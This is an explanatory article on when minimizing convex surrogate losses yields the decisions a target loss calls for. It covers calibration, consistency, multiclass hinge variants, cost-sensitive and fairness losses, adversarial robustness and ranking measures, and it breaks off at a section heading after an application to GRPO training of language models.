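# When minimizing a convex surrogate loss yields the decisions its designers wanted

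## What it means for a training loss to stand in for another loss

In machine learning, a loss function assigns a number to each mistake a model can make, and training searches for the model with the lowest average loss over a set of examples. Most systems involve two loss functions. Designers care about the target loss, such as the share of emails that a spam filter sorts wrongly. The training algorithm minimizes the surrogate loss, usually because minimizing the target loss directly is too hard. The theory of surrogate losses, a branch of statistical learning theory, is about when lowering the surrogate loss also lowers the target loss. The modern theory dates from the early 2000s and first dealt with problems that have two possible answers. It now also covers rankings, sentences and other structured outputs, classifiers that may decline to answer and, recently, language models trained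 on human preferences.

### Why training does not use the target itself

The simplest target is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A classifier with two classes, labelled −1 and +1, typically computes a real number u from the input and predicts +1 if u is positive and −1 otherwise. Suppose the right answer is +1. The loss is 1 at both u = −0.5 and u = −0.4, and it stays at 1 until u passes zero, where it jumps to 0. Gradient methods, which train nearly all large models, move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The 0-1 loss provides no such direction, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the stochastic gradient method "fails entirely" on this objective.

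Minimizing the 0-1 loss over a data set is NP-hard even for linear rules, which add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold. NP-hard means that no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Finding an approximate answer can be hard too. According to *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (2015), even when some linear rule errs on at most a fraction ε of the examples, finding one that errs on at most 1/2 − ε is NP-hard. With ε = 0.01, this means that even when a rule with 1% error exists, finding one with at most 49% error is intractable in the worst case. Real data sets may be much easier, though this isn't guaranteed.

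Practitioners therefore replace the step-shaped loss with one that changes gradually. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yu) for a true class y, equals 1.5 at u = −0.5 and 1.4 at u = −0.4 when y = +1, so a small improvement in u lowers the loss. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yu)), behaves similarly. Both are convex in u, meaning that a straight line between any two points of the graph never dips below the graph. For a differentiable convex function, any point with zero gradient is a global minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a worse point. That guarantee applies to training when the loss is convex and the model is a linear combination of features. In a neural network, the loss is convex in the outputs but not in the weights, so the guarantee no longer holds, though gradient descent can still use the slope to reduce the loss.

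Convexity makes a loss faster to minimize, usually in polynomial time. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) raises the question of how good the result is when measured by classification errors. Fiedler (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification*, describes the aim as a loss that is better suited to optimization but still encodes the original task. Making "still encodes" precise requires a few definitions.

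### The target as a table of costs

The general set-up comes from Ramaswamy and Agarwal's *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014). There are n possible outcomes y and k possible decisions t. The target loss is an n-by-k matrix whose entry ℓ(y, t) is the loss from deciding t when the outcome is y. Often the decisions are guesses at the outcome, so k = n, but a classifier that may abstain has n + 1 decisions.

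For a given input x, the label distribution p lists the probability p(y) of each outcome. Inputs rarely settle the outcome completely, so p usually spreads over several values. The expected target loss of a decision is

L(t; p) = Σ p(y) ℓ(y, t), summed over the outcomes y,

and a Bayes-optimal decision is any t that makes L(t; p) as small as possible. The target regret of a decision is the excess over that minimum, L(t; p) − min L(t′; p), where t′ runs over all decisions.

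Suppose a system has to predict whether a customer will rate a product one, two or three stars, and the probabilities of those ratings are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. Under the 0-1 loss, every wrong prediction has a loss of 1. Under the distance loss |t − y|, a prediction that is off by two stars has twice the loss of one that is off by one star.

| Decision | 0-1 cost if outcome is 1, 2, 3 | Expected 0-1 loss | Distance cost if outcome is 1, 2, 3 | Expected distance loss |
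|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 0, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.95 |
| 2 stars | 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 stars | 1, 1, 0 | 0.65 | 2, 1, 0 | 1.05 |

For the same customer, the best prediction is one star under the 0-1 loss but two stars, the least likely of the three ratings, under the distance loss. In general, the best prediction under 0-1 loss is the most probable outcome (the mode), while under distance loss it is the median, so one star is best under distance loss only if its probability is at least one half. With probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 for one, two and three stars, two stars still has the lowest expected distance loss, at 0.98 against 1.00 for either neighbour.

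In this theory, "what the designers wanted" therefore means the loss matrix, and without it even full knowledge of the probabilities does not determine the right decision. The right decision likewise depends on the metric when people use language models to judge text quality. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proves that the best possible judge predicts the annotators' majority vote when scored by accuracy, and their mean rating when scored by root mean squared error.

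### Surrogate and link

A surrogate loss s(y, u) is the penalty for the model's output u when the outcome is y. The output is a list of d real numbers, where the designer chooses d. The expected surrogate loss is S(u; p) = Σ p(y) s(y, u), and the surrogate regret is S(u; p) minus the lowest value any output could achieve. The system also needs a link, a fixed rule g that turns outputs into decisions. For the hinge loss, the usual link takes the sign of u. When u has one score per class, the link usually picks the class with the largest score.

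The choice of link can affect how accurate the decisions are. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked language models to score answers, then checked whether each model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred. A model assigns a probability to each possible score, and common practice keeps only the most likely one. Taking the mean instead was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, with no retraining. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers separately from 1 to 9, without reasoning first, accuracy on the RewardBench test set rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. The most likely scores had tied in 35% of the pairs, each of which earned half credit, and the mean picked the preferred answer in 69% of those ties, which accounts for nearly 7 of the 7.1 points gained. Keeping only the most likely score discards small differences that matter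 for comparing two answers, though not for guessing a single score.

### Consistency and calibration

A model's regret is its average regret over inputs. A surrogate and link are consistent for a target loss if, for every distribution of inputs and outcomes, whenever the surrogate regret of a sequence of models tends to zero, the target regret of the decisions obtained through the link also tends to zero. The definition covers every distribution because designers do not know which one they face.

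Checking this directly would mean reasoning about all distributions and all sequences of functions. If the model can represent any function, though, we can treat each input separately, because the output at one input doesn't constrain the output at another. The lowest achievable average surrogate loss is then the average of the lowest losses achievable at each input, and the same is true of the target loss. An input x matters only through its label distribution p, so we can study one p at a time.

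Calibration is the condition at that level. A surrogate and link are calibrated for the target if, for every label distribution p,

inf { S(u; p) : g(u) is not Bayes-optimal for p } > inf { S(u; p) : any u }.

In words, outputs that lead to a wrong decision cannot come arbitrarily close to the minimum of the surrogate. (Forecasters use "calibration" for something else, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.)

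An example from Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2022), in *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*, shows why the condition must cover scores that only come close to minimizing the expected surrogate loss. The example keeps the hinge loss but changes the link to return +1 only when u is at least 1. If the probability of +1 is 0.8, the expected hinge loss is lowest at exactly u = 1, where it equals 0.4 and the link correctly returns +1. At u = 1 − δ, for small positive δ, the expected loss is 0.4 + 0.6δ. As δ shrinks, the surrogate regret vanishes, yet the link keeps returning −1, with an error rate of 0.8 instead of 0.2. This pair would still pass a test based only on exact minimizers. That weaker requirement resembles Fisher consistency, which *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) defines, for two classes with the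 sign as link, as the requirement that every exact minimizer give the Bayes-optimal decision. Training on finite data generally stops short of an exact minimizer, so the stronger condition is more appropriate.

The central theorem is that calibration and consistency are equivalent. In *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, Tewari and Bartlett (2007) found that a method that is consistent for two classes can be inconsistent for more. Ramaswamy and Agarwal generalized their proof for the 0-1 loss to arbitrary loss matrices.

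One direction has a short proof. If calibration fails at some label distribution p, then there is a sequence of outputs whose surrogate regret tends to zero even though the link maps every one of them to a wrong decision. Suppose the data has a single input whose labels follow p, and a sequence of models produces these outputs. The models' target regret does not tend to zero, because each wrong decision has a fixed positive regret and there are only finitely many decisions.

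The proof of the other direction must handle near-ties. For each p, calibration gives a positive lower bound on the surrogate regret of wrong decisions, but this bound may approach zero as p approaches a point where two decisions are equally good. Near such a point, the wrong decision has little target regret. Ramaswamy and Agarwal use the fact that label distributions form a closed and bounded set to show that, for any tolerance ε > 0, all decisions with target regret at least ε have surrogate regret at least H(ε) > 0, where H(ε) doesn't depend on p. If the average surrogate regret is r, the share of inputs with such a decision is at most r/H(ε), and the average target regret is at most ε + M·r/H(ε), where M is the largest entry in the cost matrix. As r goes to zero, this bound approaches ε, and since ε can be arbitrarily small, the average target regret also goes to zero.

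The theorem concerns the limit, and H(ε) can be very small. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, stress that consistency does not determine a rate, so two evaluation metrics that share a consistent surrogate can still diverge during training. A recommender may get better at ordering items far down its list while its top results get worse. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) points out that bounds on target regret in terms of surrogate regret are more informative than consistency, because they limit how large the target regret can be for a given surrogate regret.

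### Estimating every probability always works

One method is consistent for every loss matrix. Let the model output one number u(j) per outcome, and penalize it by the squared error Σ (u(j) − 1[j = y])², where 1[j = y] is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. The surrogate regret is Σ (u(j) − p(j))², so the minimizer is the label distribution. The link then treats the outputs as probabilities, uses the matrix to compute the expected loss of each decision, and picks the decision with the lowest. Small errors in the estimates lead to at most a small target regret, bounded by M times the sum of the absolute errors. Ramaswamy and Agarwal prove a version of this result and note that it extends to the family of losses from whose minimizer the probabilities can be recovered. That family includes the logarithmic loss, which is standard for neural classifiers and for pretraining language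 models.

A suitable surrogate therefore always exists, and the interesting question is how much less than the full distribution a model can estimate and still support the right decisions. Estimating the full distribution takes about as many outputs as there are outcomes. If the outcome is a grammatical tag for each word of a ten-word sentence, with 40 possible tags per word, there are 40¹⁰ outcomes, roughly ten million billion.

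Sometimes far less information is enough. For the star ratings, the surrogate |u − y| with a single real output is calibrated for the distance loss because its minimizer is the median. No link makes it calibrated for the 0-1 loss. Probabilities of (0.40, 0.25, 0.35) and (0.25, 0.40, 0.35) both put the minimum at u = 2, but the most likely rating is one star for the first customer and two for the second. A link must assign a single rating to u = 2, so it will be wrong for at least one of them. Whether a surrogate discards too much information therefore depends on the target loss, and consistency is a property of the surrogate, link and loss matrix together.

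### What the theorem takes for granted

The equivalence assumes that the loss matrix is known and correct. If the true loss depends on the distance between the predicted and actual ratings, a model trained perfectly for the 0-1 loss will predict one star for the customer above, with an expected loss of 0.95 instead of 0.75. More data will not close that gap, because the model already minimizes the 0-1 loss.

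It also assumes that the labels come from the distribution that matters. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* lists ordinary ways this can fail: people decline to respond, populations change, and some populations, such as "spoken English sentences," are hard even to define. Minimizing a consistent surrogate on labels from a skewed distribution leads to the best decisions for that distribution.

Finally, the model must be able to represent any function, or at least come arbitrarily close as the data grow. Otherwise, the inputs can't be analyzed separately, because a limited model may have to worsen its output at one input to improve it at another, and the surrogate and the target may rank such tradeoffs differently. This requirement is hard to combine with the original reason for choosing a convex loss, which was the guarantee that training finds the minimum. Linear models on a fixed set of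 features have that guarantee but can represent few functions. Large neural networks can approximate any continuous function, but their training isn't guaranteed to find the minimum. Support vector machines with suitably rich kernels, which are linear in an infinite set of features, offer both, and early consistency proofs for two-class problems were about these machines.

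## 2003–2007: Which losses recover the best classifier

The early consistency proofs each covered a particular family of losses. Lugosi and Vayatis treated boosting methods but required a strictly convex and differentiable loss, which excludes the hinge loss. Steinwart proved consistency for support vector machines separately. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) found a test that covers all convex losses of the usual two-class form φ(v), where the margin v = yu is positive when the output u has the right sign. With the sign as the link and the 0-1 loss as the target, a convex φ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at v = 0 with a negative slope.

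### Why only the slope at zero matters

Let p be the probability of +1 at some input, so that the expected surrogate loss is

S(u; p) = pφ(u) + (1 − p)φ(−u).

If φ is differentiable at zero, the expected loss S has slope (2p − 1)φ′(0) at u = 0. Suppose φ′(0) is negative and +1 is the more likely class. Then this slope is negative, so some positive u has a lower expected loss than u = 0. No negative u does, because a convex function never falls below its tangent, and this tangent rises as u decreases. Every output with the wrong sign therefore has an expected loss of at least φ(0), while the best output has a strictly lower one, which is the gap that calibration requires. If −1 is more likely, the same argument works with the signs of u reversed.

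Both conditions are necessary. If φ′(0) is zero or positive and p is above 1/2, the tangent shows that no positive output gives a smaller S than u = 0. If φ instead has a kink at zero, with slope a on the left and a larger slope b on the right, then at p = 1/2, S rises at the rate (b − a)/2 in both directions from u = 0. A slight change in p changes these rates only slightly, so u = 0 remains the minimizer for p just above or just below 1/2. The link assigns the same class to u = 0 in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

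The common losses meet the condition. At v = 0, the slope is −1 for the hinge loss, −1/2 for the logistic loss, −1 for the exponential loss exp(−v) and −2 for the squared loss (1 − v)². The hinge loss has a kink at v = 1, but the condition concerns only v = 0. The squared loss meets the condition even though it penalizes confident correct answers, which have margins above 1.

The loss max(0, −v), known from the perceptron algorithm, is the hinge loss moved one unit to the left. Its kink is at zero, with slope −1 on the left and 0 on the right, and minimizing it may not recover the best classifier. An output of u = 0 has zero loss whatever p is, so a model that outputs zero everywhere minimizes the loss on any data set. Outputs close to zero can have the wrong sign and still have very little loss. If p = 0.9, for example, the output −0.001 has the wrong sign but an expected loss of only 0.0009.

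A strictly convex loss can also fail to be calibrated. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to exp(−2v) for v ≤ 0 and exp(−v) for v > 0. Its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero, so u = 0 is the minimizer for every p between 1/3 and 2/3. An input with a 65% chance of +1 therefore gets the same output as one with a 35% chance. This loss is at least as large as the 0-1 loss everywhere, so that property, which people often cite to justify a surrogate, doesn't guarantee calibration. Bartlett and colleagues do prove that every calibrated φ has the property after multiplication by some constant.

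Differentiability at zero matters more than a negative slope there, because changing the link can compensate for a positive slope but not for a kink. Tewari and Bartlett point out that max(0, 1 + v)², whose slope at zero is positive, works if the link returns the opposite of v's sign.

### From surrogate regret to extra errors

Calibration guarantees the right decisions in the limit. Bartlett and colleagues also worked out how many extra errors a given surrogate regret allows. At an input where +1 has probability p, choosing the less likely class raises the error rate by θ = |2p − 1|. For a convex calibrated loss, an output with the wrong sign costs at least φ(0), so its surrogate regret is at least

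ψ(θ) = φ(0) − S*((1 + θ)/2),

where S*(p) is the lowest expected surrogate loss at p. The function ψ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality (a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function) the relation carries over from single inputs to whole data distributions:

ψ(error regret) ≤ surrogate regret.

For the squared loss, S(u; p) = p(1 − u)² + (1 − p)(1 + u)². The minimizer is u = 2p − 1, and the minimum is 4p(1 − p) = 1 − θ². Since φ(0) = 1, ψ(θ) = θ², so the error regret is at most the square root of the surrogate regret. The same calculation for the other losses gives the following bounds.

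| Loss | Best output u | ψ(θ) | Largest error regret if surrogate regret is 0.01 | Same, if it is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | +1 or −1 | θ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Squared | 2p − 1 | θ² | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Exponential | ½ log(p/(1 − p)) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| Logistic | log(p/(1 − p)) | ½[(1 + θ) log(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)] | 0.14 | 0.014 |

(An earlier version from 2003, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, in *Large margin classifiers*, lists ψ(θ) = θ for the logistic loss. That looks like a slip, since the paper's own formula gives the expression in the table, which is close to θ²/2 for small θ.)

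These bounds are tight. For a single input with p = 0.55 under the squared loss, the best output, 0.1, has an expected loss of 0.99, and an output just below zero has an expected loss of about 1. A surrogate regret of about 0.01 is thus enough to flip the decision, which raises the error rate from 0.45 to 0.55.

The table does not rank the losses, because multiplying a loss by ten multiplies its regret by ten without changing the trained model. The bounds also don't show how much data it takes to get the surrogate regret down to 0.01. The hinge loss provides less information than the other three, because its best output is +1 whether p is 0.51 or 0.99, whereas p can be calculated from the best output of each of the others.

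The worst cases come from inputs where the two classes are almost equally likely, because a wrong decision there can add very little surrogate regret. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives a linear bound, with no square root, when p stays at least some fixed distance from 1/2. If one class has a probability of at least 0.9 at every input, a regret of 0.01 under the squared loss allows an error regret of at most 0.016, compared with 0.10 in general. Bartlett and colleagues have an intermediate result for data in which inputs with p near 1/2 exist but are rare, and the training algorithm doesn't need their frequency as an input.

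### When one mistake is worse than the other

The test above assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed positive has weight 1 − α and a false alarm has weight α, where α is between 0 and 1. The best decision is then +1 whenever p exceeds α. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, α = 0.2, and a classifier should predict +1 for any input with more than a 20% chance of being positive.

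Scott found the matching condition in 2012, and *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* restates it. Write L₊ and L₋ for the surrogate losses when the true class is +1 and −1, and assume that both are convex in u and differentiable at zero. Then the surrogate gives the right decisions if and only if

L₊′(0) < 0, L₋′(0) > 0 and αL₊′(0) + (1 − α)L₋′(0) = 0.

The equation means that the expected surrogate loss has zero slope at u = 0 when p = α, so the best output changes sign where the best decision changes. With an unweighted margin loss, the slope at u = 0 is zero only when p = 1/2. The simplest remedy is to weight an ordinary loss φ by the costs, using L₊(u) = (1 − α)φ(u) and L₋(u) = αφ(−u). These weighted losses satisfy the equation for any φ that passes the two-class test.

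The fairness paper tried such weights on 150,000 consumer credit records, in which 6.7% of borrowers became seriously late on payments. A standard support vector machine missed every late payer in the test data. With 4:1 costs, it missed 64% of them. The standard machine may have been close to optimal for equal costs, under which it is right to predict "no default" for anyone whose risk is below 50%. Part of the improvement might also come from the limits of the model, because Scott's condition doesn't cover all the ways cost weights can affect a model that can't represent every function.

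Even with the weights, the rate at which the machine caught late payers differed by 12.7 percentage points between borrowers under 25 and older ones. The paper's main subject is targets that penalize such gaps. One version of the target aims at equal rates of positive predictions across two groups. It takes the cost-weighted error and subtracts λ times the weighted error of someone who uses the decision to guess the person's group, so decisions that reveal little about the group score better. The best decision is +1 when

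p − α − λ(q − β) > 0,

where q is the probability that the person belongs to the first group and β is a cost weight for the group guesses, often the first group's share of the population.

Training replaces each of the two errors with a surrogate. The expected surrogate loss must again be flat at u = 0 exactly where the best decision changes, but that boundary now depends on both p and q. The difference between the slopes at zero for the two labels must therefore be the same in the fairness surrogate as in the accuracy surrogate, a requirement that Scott's condition doesn't include. If the fairness surrogate is twice as steep as it should be, training finds the best decisions for a tradeoff of 2λ instead of the λ the designers chose.

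There is also a limit on λ, because subtracting one loss from another can leave an objective with no minimum, and the theory then no longer applies. In a simulation with the logistic loss, this happened above λ = 1.18, where the excess fairness-aware loss rose steeply.

### When an adversary can change the input

Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. To measure robustness to such changes, researchers use a target that counts an input as an error if any point within distance ε of it gets the wrong class. Adversarial training minimizes the corresponding surrogate, the largest value of φ(yu) within that distance.

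This breaks the input-by-input analysis, because the loss at one input now depends on the model's outputs at its neighbours. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* recounts that Bao, Scott and Sugiyama found convex surrogates not to be calibrated for this target with linear models, and that Awasthi and colleagues then showed calibration to be insufficient for consistency here. The exact condition comes from Frank and Niles-Weed. For a continuous, non-increasing φ that tends to zero, Frank states it as

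inf ½(φ(u) + φ(−u)) < φ(0), over all outputs u.

At an input where the classes are equally likely, some nonzero score must have a lower expected loss than a score of zero. No convex loss φ can satisfy this requirement, because convexity implies that the average of φ(u) and φ(−u) is at least φ(0).

In a counterexample from Meunier and colleagues, the two classes are equally common and both are spread uniformly over a ball of radius ε around the origin, so the input carries no information about the class. Always predicting +1 gives an error rate of 50%, even against an adversary, and no classifier does better. A model that outputs −1/n at the origin and 1/n everywhere else has an adversarial error rate of 100%, because an adversary can move any input to the origin or slightly away from it and so always make the model predict the wrong class. Its adversarial hinge loss, however, is 1 + 1/n,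 which tends to the optimum of 1 as n grows.

Some non-convex losses satisfy the condition, such as the ramp loss. It equals 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. At u = ρ the average of φ(u) and φ(−u) is 1/2, which is below φ(0) = 1. But the ramp loss is flat wherever the model is wrong, so its gradient there is zero, which is the problem surrogates were meant to solve.

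Frank calls the counterexample "fairly atypical," and a theorem supports this. If the data have a probability density, a convex loss such as the hinge is adversarially consistent for them exactly when the best robust classifier is unique, apart from differences that don't affect its error. It isn't unique in the ball example, where "always +1" and "always −1" are equally good but disagree everywhere. Convex losses are therefore not adversarially consistent for every distribution, but they may be for the one at hand, though this would be hard to check from a sample.

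### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the model usually outputs one score per class, and the largest score wins. Zhang began the analysis of losses for such models in 2004. Tewari and Bartlett followed with a geometric condition for the 0-1 loss, which Ramaswamy and Agarwal extended to any loss matrix. It compares two ways of dividing up the label distributions:

- For each decision t, the set Q(t) contains the label distributions p for which t has the lowest expected target loss.
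- For each output u, the set N(u) contains the label distributions p for which u has the lowest expected surrogate loss.

Under the 0-1 loss, Q(t) contains the distributions in which no class is more probable than t. With three classes, the label distributions form a triangle, and Q(1), Q(2) and Q(3) are equal four-sided pieces that meet at its center.

If a surrogate is calibrated, every N(u) must fit inside a single Q(t). Otherwise, whichever decision the link assigns to u will be wrong for some distribution at which u is optimal. This happened with the star ratings, where one output was best for two customers who needed different predictions. A kink at zero causes the same problem with two classes, because u = 0 is then optimal for values of p on both sides of 1/2.

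Ramaswamy and Agarwal also prove a partial converse. A loss works if there are finitely many outputs whose sets N(u) together cover all label distributions, with each set inside some Q(t). For the two-class hinge loss, the outputs +1 and −1 suffice.

Tewari and Bartlett's geometric picture helps find losses that fail to recover the best classifier. They plot each output as a point whose coordinates are its losses, one per class, and fill in the set of points to make it convex. The expected loss is a sum of the coordinates weighted by the class probabilities p, so minimizing it means sliding a flat plane, tilted according to p, until it touches the set. Only one tilt fits at a smooth point of the surface, but many fit at a corner. If the loss treats all classes alike, the corners that can cause failure are those where two or more classes tie for the lowest loss.

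### The Crammer–Singer loss

Crammer and Singer proposed a natural extension of the hinge loss in 2001. It compares the true class's score with the best of the others:

s(y, u) = max(0, 1 − u(y) + max u(j)), where j runs over the other classes.

The loss is zero if the true class's score exceeds every other score by at least 1. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so class 1 is the right decision. If all scores are zero, the loss is 1 whichever class occurs, so the expected loss is 1. The scores (1, 0, 0) correctly favour class 1, and their loss is 0 when class 1 occurs and 2 when it doesn't. Their expected loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is higher than when all scores are zero.

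No other scores give a lower expected loss than the tie. Suppose the top class has probability q and leads the runner-up by a gap g. The loss is at least 1 − g if the top class occurs and at least 1 + g otherwise, so the expected loss is at least 1 + (1 − 2q)g. When q is below 1/2, this bound exceeds 1 for any positive g. Lowering only the third score also raises the expected loss, so the minimizer must tie all three classes. The same is true at (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), where class 2 is the right decision. Because both distributions have the same minimizing scores, no link can distinguish them.

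If one class does have a majority, the loss works. At (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the scores (1, 0, 0) have an expected loss of 0.8, and the tie still costs 1.0. With two classes the likelier one always has at least half the probability, which is why the hinge loss never runs into this problem. Replacing the hinge by a smooth function doesn't help, because taking the maximum over the other classes creates a corner of its own. (The tie is useful if the classifier may abstain, and Ramaswamy and Agarwal found the loss to be calibrated for such a target.)

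### Constructions that work

Weston and Watkins's loss sums φ(u(y) − u(j)) over the other classes j instead of taking the largest term. With the hinge as φ, it is still inconsistent. At probabilities 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the expected loss is minimized by the scores (1, 1, 0), which put the third class last but tie the first two. Their expected loss is 1.45, compared with 1.65 for (1, 0, 0) and 1.55 for (2, 1, 0). Smoothing does help here, and using the squared hinge max(0, 1 − v)² makes the loss consistent.

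Lee, Lin and Wahba found a version that is consistent with the ordinary hinge. Their loss ignores the true class's score and adds up max(0, 1 + u(j)) over the wrong classes, while the scores must sum to zero. The expected loss is then

Σ (1 − p(j)) max(0, 1 + u(j)), summed over all classes j.

A score of −1 adds nothing to the expected loss, and each unit above −1 for class j adds 1 − p(j). Because the scores sum to zero, K classes have a total of at least K units above −1, and the expected loss is smallest when K units all go to the most probable class. In the example where Crammer–Singer failed, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the scores (2, −1, −1) give an expected loss of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Three zeros give 2.0, and assigning the score of 2 to either of the other classes gives 2.1.

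This construction can fail even when φ passes the two-class test. Tewari and Bartlett consider φ(v) = max(1 − 2v, 2 − v, 0), which has slope −1 at zero and so is calibrated for two classes. It also has a kink at v = −1, which in the Lee–Lin–Wahba construction doubles the rate at which the loss grows once a score exceeds 1. With class probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the scores that minimize the expected loss are (1, 1, −2), so the first two classes tie. Zhang showed that the construction works if φ is convex, has a negative slope at zero, and has no kinks at zero or below.

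Smoothness alone isn't enough either. With two classes, the loss φ(yu) amounts to giving the classes opposite scores and applying φ to the true class's score. The obvious extension to more classes uses the loss φ(u(y)) and requires the scores to sum to zero. Take the exponential loss and class probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The scores (n, 2n, −3n) have an expected loss of 0.6 exp(−n) + 0.4 exp(−2n), which tends to zero as n grows, but class 2 always has the largest score even though class 1 is the most likely. The third class never occurs, so its score can fall without limit while the other two rise, with either one larger.

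Tewari and Bartlett's comparison of the four constructions, for φ that are all calibrated with two classes, comes out as follows.

| Loss when the true class is y | Hinge | Squared hinge | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crammer–Singer: largest φ(u(y) − u(j)) | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Weston–Watkins: sum of φ(u(y) − u(j)) | inconsistent | consistent | consistent |
| Lee–Lin–Wahba: sum of φ(−u(j)), scores sum to zero | consistent | consistent | consistent |
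| True class's score only: φ(u(y)), scores sum to zero | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |

Estimating all the probabilities also avoids these difficulties. *Consistency vs. Realizable H-Consistency* (2013) describes a multiclass logistic loss that Zhang had proved consistent. Each class has its own yes-or-no problem, and the scores are unconstrained. The best score for class j is log(p(j)/(1 − p(j))). At probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the scores are about −0.41, −0.85 and −0.85. All three are negative because each class is more likely to be absent than present, but class 1 still has the largest score.

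## From 2010: Why scoring items separately fails for some ranking goals

Search engines and recommender systems have to put items in order. Ten items can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so a model with one output per order is impractical. Designers usually have the model give each item a single score, train the scores with a convex loss, and sort the items by score. The prediction dimension is then the number of items, and the link is the sorting step. This method finds the best order for some targets, but for others no convex loss on the scores does so for every data distribution, even with unlimited data.

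### Six measures of a ranking

In the table, y is the relevance grade, starting at 0, that a user or judge gives an item. Lower values are better for pairwise disagreement, and higher values are better for the rest.

| Measure | Definition | Can a convex loss plus sorting optimize it? |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one, with ties counting half | Yes, with suitable losses |
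| Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) | Sum of (2^y − 1)/log₂(1 + rank) over the items | Yes |
| Normalized DCG (NDCG) | DCG divided by the highest DCG possible for those grades | Yes, with suitable scores |
| Average precision (AP) | For each relevant item, the share of items at its rank or above that are relevant, averaged over the relevant items | No |
| Expected reciprocal rank (ERR) | Expected value of 1/rank for the item at which a user reading from the top stops, where each item satisfies the user with probability (2^y − 1)/2^(highest grade) | No |
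| Pairwise disagreement | Number of a judge's preferences "i over j" that the ranking reverses | No |

Mean average precision (MAP) is AP averaged over queries.

These measures can give different results for the same users. Calauzènes and Usunier, in *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (2020), give the example of the query "jaguar", which can mean the animal or the car. Suppose 8 of 13 users want the animal and 5 want the car, and two pages are about the animal and one is about the car. With grades of 0 and 1, the expected values are as follows.

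| Order | DCG | NDCG | AP | ERR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal, animal, car | 1.196 | 0.808 | 0.744 | 0.449 |
| animal, car, animal | 1.166 | 0.809 | 0.705 | 0.455 |
| car, animal, animal | 1.081 | 0.811 | 0.744 | 0.397 |

ERR is highest when the car page is in the middle, because every user then finds something useful in the top two. AP is highest when the animal pages are together, whether above or below the car page.

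### Where sorting works

DCG multiplies each item's gain by a discount that depends only on the item's rank. The best order therefore sorts items by expected gain, from highest to lowest, and a model can learn these expected gains by squared-error regression on 2^y − 1.

For NDCG, the regression target has to be the gain divided by the user's highest possible DCG. In the jaguar example, this gives the car page an expected value of 0.385 and each animal page 0.377, so the car page goes first. A model trained on the undivided gains would learn 0.385 for the car page and 0.615 for each animal page. Sorting by those values would put both animal pages first, which gives the lowest NDCG of the three orders.

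AUC compares scores across inputs, such as two patients or two emails, so the best scoring function ranks inputs by their probability of being positive. A common surrogate applies a loss φ to the difference between a positive example's score and a negative one's. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, prove that this surrogate is consistent if φ is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, with a negative slope at zero. The logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses meet these conditions.

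Gao and Zhou prove that the ordinary hinge loss is inconsistent for AUC even though it is calibrated for every pair of inputs. For any single pair, the expected hinge loss is lowest when the input more likely to be positive scores higher by exactly 1. But three scores can't all be 1 apart. Suppose three equally common inputs have probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 of being positive. The scores 0, 1 and 1 minimize the expected loss, so the second and third inputs tie. Their total loss over the three pairs is 1.04, compared with 1.06 for the correctly ordered scores 0, 1 and 2. As with adversarial training, the loss at one input depends on the outputs at others, so calibration no longer implies consistency.

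The result has a recent application to language models. GRPO trains a model by sampling several answers to a question and comparing each answer's reward with the group's average. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, measured how often a model assigns a higher average log-probability per token to a correct answer than to a wrong one, which is an AUC. During GRPO training on mathematics problems, accuracy rose while this AUC fell. They show that the GRPO gradient is that of a pairwise AUC surrogate with φ(t) = −t, which is inconsistent. Widening a gap between two answers' scores that is already large and correct lowers this loss as much as narrowing a gap with the wrong sign by the same amount. Replacing it with a logistic loss improved the AUC by up to 15% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy similar to GRPO's or better.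 The new method also discards some answers that are likely to give misleading feedback, so the improvement may not be due to the loss alone. The consistency theorem assumes a fixed data distribution, whereas here the answers come from the model being trained.

### A failure with three items

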